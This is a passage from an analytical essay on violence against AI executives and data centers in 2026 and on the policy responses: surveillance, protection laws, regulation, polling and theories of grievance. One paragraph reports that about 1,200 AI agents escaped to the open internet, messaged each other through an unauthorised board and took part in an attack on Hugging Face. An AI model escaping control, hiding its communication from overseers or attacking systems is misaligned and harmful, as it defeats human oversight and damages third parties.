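American agencies have begun to use a new category for these threats. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) summarises unpublished reports that the magazine Wired obtained. They reportedly came from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence.

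The warnings vary greatly in how specific they are. A center in northern Virginia reported that anti-government extremists had already done some planning against data centers, which is particular conduct that police can investigate. A paper from western Pennsylvania listed state-sponsored groups, criminals and environmental extremists as possible attackers, a list too broad to give officers much guidance. New York counterterrorism officials warned that widespread use of AI could "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence.

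The New York warning raises the most serious civil-liberties problem. Any large protest could turn violent, so its reasoning would justify watching almost any popular movement. The FBI told Wired that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes that break federal law or threaten national security. That is a reasonable standard, but agents did not meet it when they investigated Greenpeace.

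Police have difficulty identifying potential attackers. According to the CTC Sentinel analysis, many counterterrorism systems look for known organisations, flows of money or loyalty to a defined ideology. A resident furious about a planning decision might show none of these signs before attacking someone. Opponents of AI come from both left and right, and their concerns include jobs, surveillance and the environment. Agencies that cannot recognise a dangerous group may be tempted to watch everyone who shares a complaint.

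Treating opposition to AI as a warning sign of violence would be inefficient as well as unfair. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, found hundreds of threatening posts about AI online, but they were a small fraction of the discussion. The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking for signs that someone is preparing to attack a specific target, rather than for opposition to AI. It also repeats CTC Sentinel's warning that treating lawful opponents as a security threat may convince some of them that peaceful protest is useless. These objections carry extra weight because terrorism specialists have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

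The warning about radicalisation is still a prediction, because none of the four attacks provides evidence that surveillance drove anyone to violence. The harm to lawful protest is easier to believe, though in the data-center dispute, arrests at public meetings may deter ordinary residents more than an intelligence report they never see.

### Whether AI companies need a protection law

Congress created special offences after attacks on laboratories and clinics, but prosecutors in the AI cases have used ordinary ones. Moreno-Gama could receive a life sentence under California's attempted murder law, and the Mesa indictment includes arson, burglary, weapons and criminal-damage charges. A special offence for attacking AI companies would add little to such severe penalties.

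Federal law already provides up to 20 years in prison for deliberately doing more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility such as the substation. If the Mesa suspect was aiming at the data center, the attack would count as secondary targeting, because the substation belongs to the utility that supplies the data center. Even then, prosecutors would not need a new law modelled on the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 to prosecute the attack.

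Such a law would make more difference against a long campaign of threats and minor damage aimed at the builders, banks or insurers that data centers depend on. But activists could lawfully do much of what hurt Huntingdon, and councils have already blocked data centers without any pressure on suppliers. The law would also pose a familiar risk to protest. If it defined interference broadly, a company could try to use it against residents who obstruct a building site or disrupt a meeting.

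A bill of this kind would probably face more resistance in Congress than the 2006 act did. Voters from both parties oppose data centers, and some members of Congress openly share campaigners' fears about advanced AI. Those members would have reason to insist on strong exemptions for speech and protest.

### What campaigners said and did

Lawful opponents quickly condemned the April violence. In Indianapolis, the neighbourhood group Protect Martindale Brightwood said it would not let violence "define this movement" and asked everyone to focus on respectful engagement, Mirror Indy reports. The project's developer, Metrobloks, also called the violence unacceptable. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

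PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Moreno-Gama had used its forum on Discord, a chat platform. The group said he had joined about two years earlier, had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord banned him after the attack for his behaviour elsewhere.

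The man's connection to PauseAI is closer than any established between Kaczynski and the environmentalists whom commentators blamed for his bombings, but it is still slight. PauseAI could say what the man had done in its forum and what position he held, whereas Earth First! could never say with the same confidence who belonged to it. Disclosing the number of messages gave opponents a figure to quote, but reporters would probably have found the messages anyway, and silence might have looked like concealment.

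Five months earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, according to Wired. Stop AI, a smaller protest group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, said it had expelled him for assaulting another member, and that he had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It also said it had warned the police. If its account is right, the group did much more than condemn violence, because it removed a member and passed on information that could have protected people at the companies it opposes.

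The value of these statements depends partly on whether the public hears them. The Indianapolis group was a good candidate for a positive radical flank effect because it had its own name and a local purpose, and it issued a statement immediately. PauseAI was in a harder position because the suspect's alleged fear of extinction resembled its own. Attendance, donations and membership before and after April would be better evidence of whether either group gained or lost than the statements are.

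### Whether regulation slowed after April

Since April, states and federal agencies have continued to act on AI, and some politicians have proposed stricter rules than before. Most of the public record therefore suggests that the attacks did not badly discredit the case for regulating AI. If they had, legislators might have dropped bills, weakened them or avoided the subject.

The clearest example is Illinois, which in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home, became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The law regulates the developers and does not punish people who attack them. The violence did not prevent the law, but it is unknown whether the law would have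 been stronger otherwise.

New York's RAISE Act is weaker evidence because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, before the attacks. It shows only that the attacks did not stop the state from carrying out an existing law. New York has opened registration for the companies the act covers, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, from The Paypers (2026), says that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

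In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic federal bill. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also direct the United States to seek similar bans abroad.

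The bill is far from becoming law and would face powerful opponents, but it is useful evidence of how acceptable it is to worry publicly about losing control of AI. Sanders and Casar spoke openly about that risk five months after a man who allegedly wrote about extinction had attacked Altman's home. They apparently felt they could ask for a ban without defending themselves first, whereas Bill Joy, even after the Unabomber's arrest, thought he had to explain that he was no Luddite.

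The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, also began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer and confirmed in October that it had sent them subpoenas, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The subpoenas are evidence of closer scrutiny more than of new rules, because the commission was using powers it already had and subpoenas can end without further action.

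### Other reasons for the new rules and inquiries

The behaviour of AI systems gave legislators much better reasons to act than the attacks did, so none of this shows that the attacks helped. TechSpot reports that the announcement of the Sanders and Casar bill cited an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped to the open internet. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry over the breach. According to Reuters, as cited by TechSpot, investigators also found unauthorised messages from OpenAI's agents on more than ten other websites.

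These incidents were focusing events that drew attention to the technology itself, much as the Pennsylvania tapes drew attention to the treatment of baboons. They gave officials new information about a danger they could regulate, whereas a firebomb at an executive's home gave them no information about whether AI was safe. The federal subpoenas fit this explanation, since the commission asked about the companies' own safety incidents.

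Warnings from insiders also mattered. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to the risk then surged. A researcher who gives up a job at a leading company is far more credible than someone charged with attempted murder, and politicians could quote Coxon without having to condemn his methods.

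Some pressure against regulation was also unrelated to the violence. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If a state had abandoned a bill in the summer of 2026, either that order or the attacks could have been the reason. Local disputes offer a better test, because the shooting at Gibson's home got more attention in Indianapolis than elsewhere. Researchers could compare votes on data centers there and in similar cities, using a difference-in-differences estimate. With an attack in only one of the cities, the estimate would be imprecise, but it would require less guesswork than comparing national events.

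### Polls before and after the attacks

Public anxiety about AI was high before April. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about its growing use rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index was published three days after the attack on Altman's home, but its surveys must have taken place earlier. It found that nervousness about AI was growing, although most people thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An NBC News survey, which SOFX cited in June, found that 46% of registered voters had a negative view of AI.

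These figures cannot show a change caused by the attacks, because they come from different questions and different groups of people. A proper comparison needs the same question, put to similar samples just before and just after April 10. Even then, a small effect would be hard to see. If 46% of 1,000 people have a negative view in one poll, the smallest change that a second poll of the same size could reliably distinguish from chance is about

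1.96 × √(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A drop as large as the one in support for the Barcelona protest movement, about 12 points, would stand out. A drop of 2 or 3 points would not.

Pollsters would also need to ask about more than AI in general. The attacks could have made people dislike PauseAI, for example, while leaving their view of AI unchanged or making them more worried about it. Pollsters would need to ask about Altman separately, since he was both a victim and the head of a company that many people distrust. Days before the attack, *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation that discussed concerns about him and OpenAI.

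Later events make a comparison with autumn polls even harder to interpret. By then Americans had heard about escaped AI agents, layoffs and researchers' resignations, and TechSpot described many of them as turning against AI. Crawford's account of the midterms suggests that the industry won little sympathy from voters, though candidates lose elections for many reasons. The attacks may have reduced support for AI's critics, with these other events more than making up the loss. The record does rule out a backlash strong enough to stop states from regulating AI or to keep politicians from calling for a ban, at least for attacks in which nobody died.

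## The dispute over who is to blame, and the choices for AI policy

After the April attacks, people argued about who besides the attackers was responsible. Some blamed the scientists and campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Others blamed executives who describe enormous disruption as inevitable, or governments that give the public no effective way to object. The answer affects policy, because people who blame the warnings will want scientists and campaigners to tone them down, while people who blame unresponsive government will want more hearings and stricter rules.

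### Warnings of human extinction

A person who believes that a few companies are about to cause everyone's death might see killing an executive as self-defence. This seems to be the reasoning in a document that officials say Daniel Moreno-Gama was carrying when police arrested him over the attack on Sam Altman's home. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes his online record as moving from an interest in AI safety to a fear of extinction, and then to endorsing martyrdom for the cause.

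Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that "increasingly apocalyptic rhetoric" may create an urgency that leads some people to violence. Altman also asked people to tone down their rhetoric. *Fortune* called the suspect an "AI doomer" in the headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). That is a common nickname for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, so it also covers campaigners who had condemned the attack.

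Defenders of the warnings reply that a warning's truth does not depend on who acts on it. If advanced AI really could kill everyone, keeping quiet to avoid provoking a few violent people would be a terrible mistake. If the danger is imaginary, people should have stopped repeating the warning before April, because it was already wrong. The decision depends mostly on evidence about AI, which an attack does not provide. The risk of violence could change the decision only if the warning was barely worth giving anyway.

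The warning also does not imply that violence is justified. To justify violence, a person would also have to believe that killing would prevent the disaster and that nothing lawful could. The first is very hard to believe, because OpenAI would appoint a new chief executive and its competitors would keep working. The groups best known for these warnings condemned the attack. They also have a practical reason to oppose violence, which could lose them supporters and access to politicians. Garen Wintemute, who leads a series of surveys on political violence, says in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Do Americans support political violence?* that promoting such violence "may exact a political cost".

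The warnings may still have influenced the suspect. Even a true warning can contribute to a crime, and he might never have thought of Altman if he had not read about extinction. But his lawyers say he was in a mental health crisis, and nobody can tell from one case whether the warnings or the crisis mattered more. The warnings explain little about the other attacks, where the only public evidence of motive concerns data centers.

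People who warn about a technology control how they phrase their warnings. Others can check a claim that the technology might kill everyone, but calling a named executive a murderer, or announcing that lawful politics has already failed, supplies the further reasoning a violent reader needs to justify an attack. A group can avoid such language without softening its cause, as the National Right to Life Committee did after David Gunn's murder.

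These warnings come from within the industry as well as from its critics. Abrams points out that Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

### Talk of inevitable upheaval

*'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear AI described as both inevitable and disruptive. Executives have given people reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) says that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. It quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who says "Disruption has winners and losers" and thinks many Americans doubt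 that they will be among the winners.

Online threats fit this explanation fairly well. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) surveyed posts about data centers and found that calls to destroy the buildings before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes. The attacks of 2026 fit less well, because no public evidence connects any of them to a lost job.

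Anyone who defends the extinction warnings because they may be true has to defend executives' warnings about job losses on the same grounds. If AI is going to eliminate many jobs, workers are better off hearing about it early. But executives are building the systems that would eliminate those jobs. When they call the losses inevitable, they are partly describing their own plans, and workers may reasonably ask why they don't change them.

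### The lack of effective ways to object

Abrams puts much of the blame on government. She argues that officials have become too close to technology companies and have not responded to public demands for regulation. When people lose trust in the system, she writes, for some "violence can seem like the only answer". In surveys she cites, only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

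Research on anger gives this explanation some support. *Fueling the fire* (2026) used a survey of 1,713 American adults to study how anger combines with external political efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to people like oneself. Dolan (2026) reports in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* that intense anger tended to increase support for undemocratic practices only among people who felt politicians ignored them. The survey questioned different people at different times, so it cannot show whether feeling ignored came first.

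Following the same people over time is more informative. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention did this from 2022 to 2023 and found that support for political violence fell among 19.9% of respondents, rose among 14.2% and stayed the same among the rest. People who said they had given up on politics tended to become more supportive, and people whose finances had improved tended to become less so. But among those who already thought violence was justified in 2022, no life event in the study was associated with a change of view. Responsive government may therefore do more to stop people from accepting violence than to change the minds of those who already accept it.

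The effect of alienation also varies. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries. People who felt society shut out their group were more likely to support political violence, but their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken that link.

The explanation also fits some attackers better than others. Anti-abortion extremists turned to murder after their lawful efforts repeatedly failed. Theodore Kaczynski thought all reform was futile, so no hearing would have satisfied him. Opponents of data centers have had many lawful successes, and The Soufan Center cites a count of hundreds of local groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. The gunman in Indianapolis struck after a project won approval, but losing a vote is different from having no say. People who fear extinction from AI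 have a stronger complaint, since a town council can do nothing about superintelligence and the federal bill to ban it is far from becoming law.

### Two theories of anti-technology violence

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote the book *Stop the Machines*, identifies three kinds of grievance behind resistance to technology, as The Soufan Center summarises them:

- Material grievances are about jobs and livelihoods.
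- Ontological grievances are about identity and belonging, and arise when people think technology is eroding communities or cutting them off from nature.
- Existential grievances come from a belief that certain technologies are incompatible with humanity.

Lubrano found these ideas mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article by Abrams for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says all three see technology as one great machine that people must dismantle completely. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, adds that they expect an imminent apocalypse to sweep away the existing order.

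These categories help sort complaints about AI but are less useful for judging who is dangerous. Existential grievances include both the worry that a superintelligent system could escape control and an eco-extremist's wish to end industrial society. Many people who worry about superintelligence work in AI and approve of most other technology.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote the CTC Sentinel analysis of possible targets, thinks terrorism researchers have paid too much attention to how terrorists might use AI, and wants them to study how AI's effects on society could lead to violence. According to Abrams's summary, Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances about the economy, about state and institutional power, and about social and personal life. These grievances are made worse by an "accountability gap", in which AI contributes to a harm and nobody can identify a person who made the decision.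 For example, software might deny someone a benefit months after its designers finished their work. They are also made worse by a "tempo problem", in which technology changes faster than regulators and courts can respond. People who cannot find anyone responsible may blame whoever is visible.

Veilleux-Lepage accepts that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and almost none become violent, so he presents the grievances as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. This makes the theory hard to test, because nearly everyone in a country that uses AI has at least one of them. The accountability gap also fits the two best-known attacks poorly. Ron Gibson had publicly supported a particular building and Altman runs a particular company, so it was easy to see what each was responsible for. The gap might better explain a future attack by someone harmed by an automated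 decision.

He mainly recommends human oversight of important automated decisions, clear lines of responsibility and accessible ways to appeal. These recommendations do not depend on the theory, because the measures would be worth having even if they prevented no violence.

### Surveys of fear and of support for violence

GNET quotes a 2026 study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. An association is robust if it remains when researchers change their statistical model, but it can still be small. If the correlation were 0.2, for example, differences in fear would account for only 4% of the differences in support for violence:

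0.2² = 0.04

The association also does not show that fear of technology makes people support violence. People who distrust every institution may both fear technology and think violence is justified. Someone already attracted to violence may look for a frightening cause. Some respondents agree with almost any survey statement, which can make unrelated attitudes seem connected.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could randomly assign people to read about extinction, job losses or an unrelated subject, and tell half of each group about an effective lawful way to respond. If support for violence rose only among people who read about extinction and were not told of a lawful response, the warnings and the lack of options would both be to blame.

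The Soufan Center's surveys of online posts are evidence about what angry people say. Its researchers read some posts and collected others automatically. By May 2026 the most common threat was still sabotage of data centers, and The Soufan Center described the number of violent comments as small but growing. That number would probably grow if more people discussed AI, even if the share of violent comments stayed the same. Messages supporting the man accused of attacking Altman's home were far fewer than those that followed the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson.

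Support for political violence in general has not risen along with worry about AI. Researchers at UC Davis regularly ask Americans whether violence is usually or always justified to advance various political objectives. In 2022, 32.8% said it was for at least one, according to PsyPost's *Study finds decline in support for political violence in the United States*. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that support fell in 2023 and changed little in 2024. UC Davis Health gives 32.3% for 2024 and 35.6% for 2025. These levels are not strictly comparable across reports because they depend on who was surveyed and how many objectives were listed.

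Support for violence then fell again in mid-2026, after the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to commit physical harm dropped across the political spectrum. The April attacks therefore did not set off a general rise in support for violence, although the survey was not about AI companies.

The share of Americans who are dangerous is far lower than even 35.6%. Only 1% to 2% of strong Democrats and of MAGA Republicans told the UC Davis researchers that they were very or completely willing to injure someone for a political objective. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) puts support for acts such as partisan murder below 1%. According to *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State University's IDEA,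 Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask people follow-up questions and found that far fewer endorsed violence than ordinary polls had suggested.

People can answer very differently when asked about a real and unpopular victim. In a poll cited by The Soufan Center, 41% of people aged 18 to 29 called Thompson's killing acceptable or somewhat acceptable. Pollsters who want to know how the public would react to an attack on an AI executive should ask about one directly.

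### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI's opponents have much less in common than the members of earlier movements did. A resident with a rising electricity bill, a programmer who has lost work and a scientist who fears extinction want different things. This should limit guilt by association, because a shooting over a data center gives people little reason to distrust someone who wants safety audits. The label "anti-technology extremism" encourages such distrust by putting all these concerns in one category. Opponents' aims also differ too much for any single concession to satisfy everyone, so safety audits, for example, would do nothing for the resident with the rising electricity bill.

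Experts and insiders are more divided about AI than they were about most of the earlier practices. Scientists who experimented on animals or bred GM crops mostly defended their work, and Kaczynski had few respectable allies. In AI, some of the strongest calls for limits come from leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and insiders such as Jacob Coxon. The closest precedent is gene-splicing, where scientists also raised the alarm themselves. Their support is probably the best reason to expect concern about AI to survive violence committed in its name.

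The leading AI companies are few and rich, so they are hard to frighten. Smaller AI developers and construction firms are more exposed, as medium-sized abortion clinics and Huntingdon Life Sciences were. A long campaign of intimidation might therefore leave the biggest companies with a larger share of the industry. Lawful regulation is also easier when there are few companies, because officials have only a handful of developers to inspect.

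Unlike software, data centers need a physical site, which local officials usually have to approve. A national dispute can therefore put a councillor at risk, much as the abortion dispute endangered receptionists and volunteer escorts. Neighbours complain about concrete problems, such as electricity use. Data centers use up to 26% of Virginia's electricity, according to The Soufan Center. But a company that loses one site can usually build in another county, an option the owners of the Lemóniz nuclear plant didn't have, so stopping a single project may do little to slow AI.

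Many officials believe their country's power in the world depends on AI, which no government believed about abortion clinics or tests on beagles. Abrams reports that the Justice Department has called Elon Musk's company xAI "vital" to national security efforts. In a Gallup poll cited by the Soufan Center, about 79% of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A government that sees AI this way will probably protect AI companies even more readily than Britain protected Huntingdon, and may be quicker to treat their critics as a security problem. Rivalry between countries also strengthens the argument that strict rules at home would simply help China. An international agreement could counter that argument in a way that attacking an American company cannot.

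### Punishing conduct or widening the terrorism label

Ordinary criminal law already covers attacks like these, so the main choice is how widely the police should look for future attackers. A broad category such as anti-technology extremism can help national investigators connect threats that local police would treat as unrelated, and may help them notice people who belong to no organisation. Abrams describes a case in which the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a sports event at the White House. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centers' use of water. Officers who watched only known environmental groups could easily miss such a person.

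The objection is that complaints about water are common at council meetings and almost useless for predicting violence. Suppose that 10 million adults strongly oppose AI and that ten of them will attack someone. An agency has a screening method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which would be extraordinarily accurate. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and the chance that any flagged person was an attacker would be

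9 / (9 + 100,000) ≈ 0.00009

or about one in 11,000. Investigating all of them would use up officers' time and frighten many lawful campaigners.

Lubrano wants agencies to avoid the mistakes they made with earlier forms of extremism, but "something tells me that we're not off to a great start," he says in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. Abrams, like the Counter Extremism Project, wants agencies to look for signs of violent intent. She also wants them to apply the law equally across party lines. Without the broad label, police could still share evidence of threats and planning nationally, which would provide most of the label's benefit. They do not need a file on everyone who opposes a data center to share that evidence, and the FBI's investigation of Greenpeace is a good reason not to keep one.

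### Protecting staff, officials and buildings

The earlier cases strongly support protection, because fear drove doctors and scientists out of their work even when the public sided with them. Protection also punishes nobody for their opinions. However, it costs money and may shift attacks onto people who are less protected.

Public money would do more good protecting local officials than AI companies, because major AI companies can pay for their own security and a township treasurer can't. AlterNet reports that some of these companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts. States could pay for security at meetings, keep officials' home addresses out of public records and investigate threats quickly. But councils should avoid closing their meetings, which are among the few places where residents can object in person.

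### Keeping lawful objection open

Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centers in June while they studied the effects on local communities, according to Abrams. She thinks such measures could relieve some of the pressure behind the violence. The survey research on anger and the number of disputes that residents have settled without violence both give her view some support.

Critics can reply that a moratorium soon after a shooting looks like a reward for it. A moratorium can also delay jobs and tax revenue, and it would not satisfy someone who fears human extinction or rejects reform altogether. Any claim that it would prevent an attack is a guess, because the evidence is about attitudes rather than violence, and very few people ever attack anyone.

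A better reason to listen to residents is that they have to live beside the building. Councils can publish estimates of water and electricity use before they vote, give written reasons for their decisions and allow appeals. These steps cost much less than a moratorium, and a council can still approve a project that most residents oppose. Officials can also make it look less like they are rewarding the attack by keeping to the timetable they had before it.

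### Judging safety rules after an attack

The simplest principle for legislators is to support or oppose a safety rule for the same reasons they had the day before the attack. A legislator who drops a good bill because a violent man shared its aims, or passes a bad one to calm people like him, has let him decide the matter. The Illinois audit law suggests that legislators can judge a bill separately from the violence.

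A short delay in legislating after an attack can be sensible, particularly if legislators need protection themselves. But a general policy of waiting until tempers cool would let anyone stop a bill by committing a crime in its name, including someone who secretly opposed it. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation would also gain from every attack on them.

The principle is harder to apply when a crime reveals information, which firebombings and shootings seldom do. Officials would have been wrong to ignore the mistreatment of baboons at the University of Pennsylvania just because the tapes that showed it were stolen. If someone stole documents showing that an AI company had hidden a dangerous failure, the authorities could prosecute the thief and still investigate the company. They should check the documents first, since the thief may have selected or edited them to support a cause.
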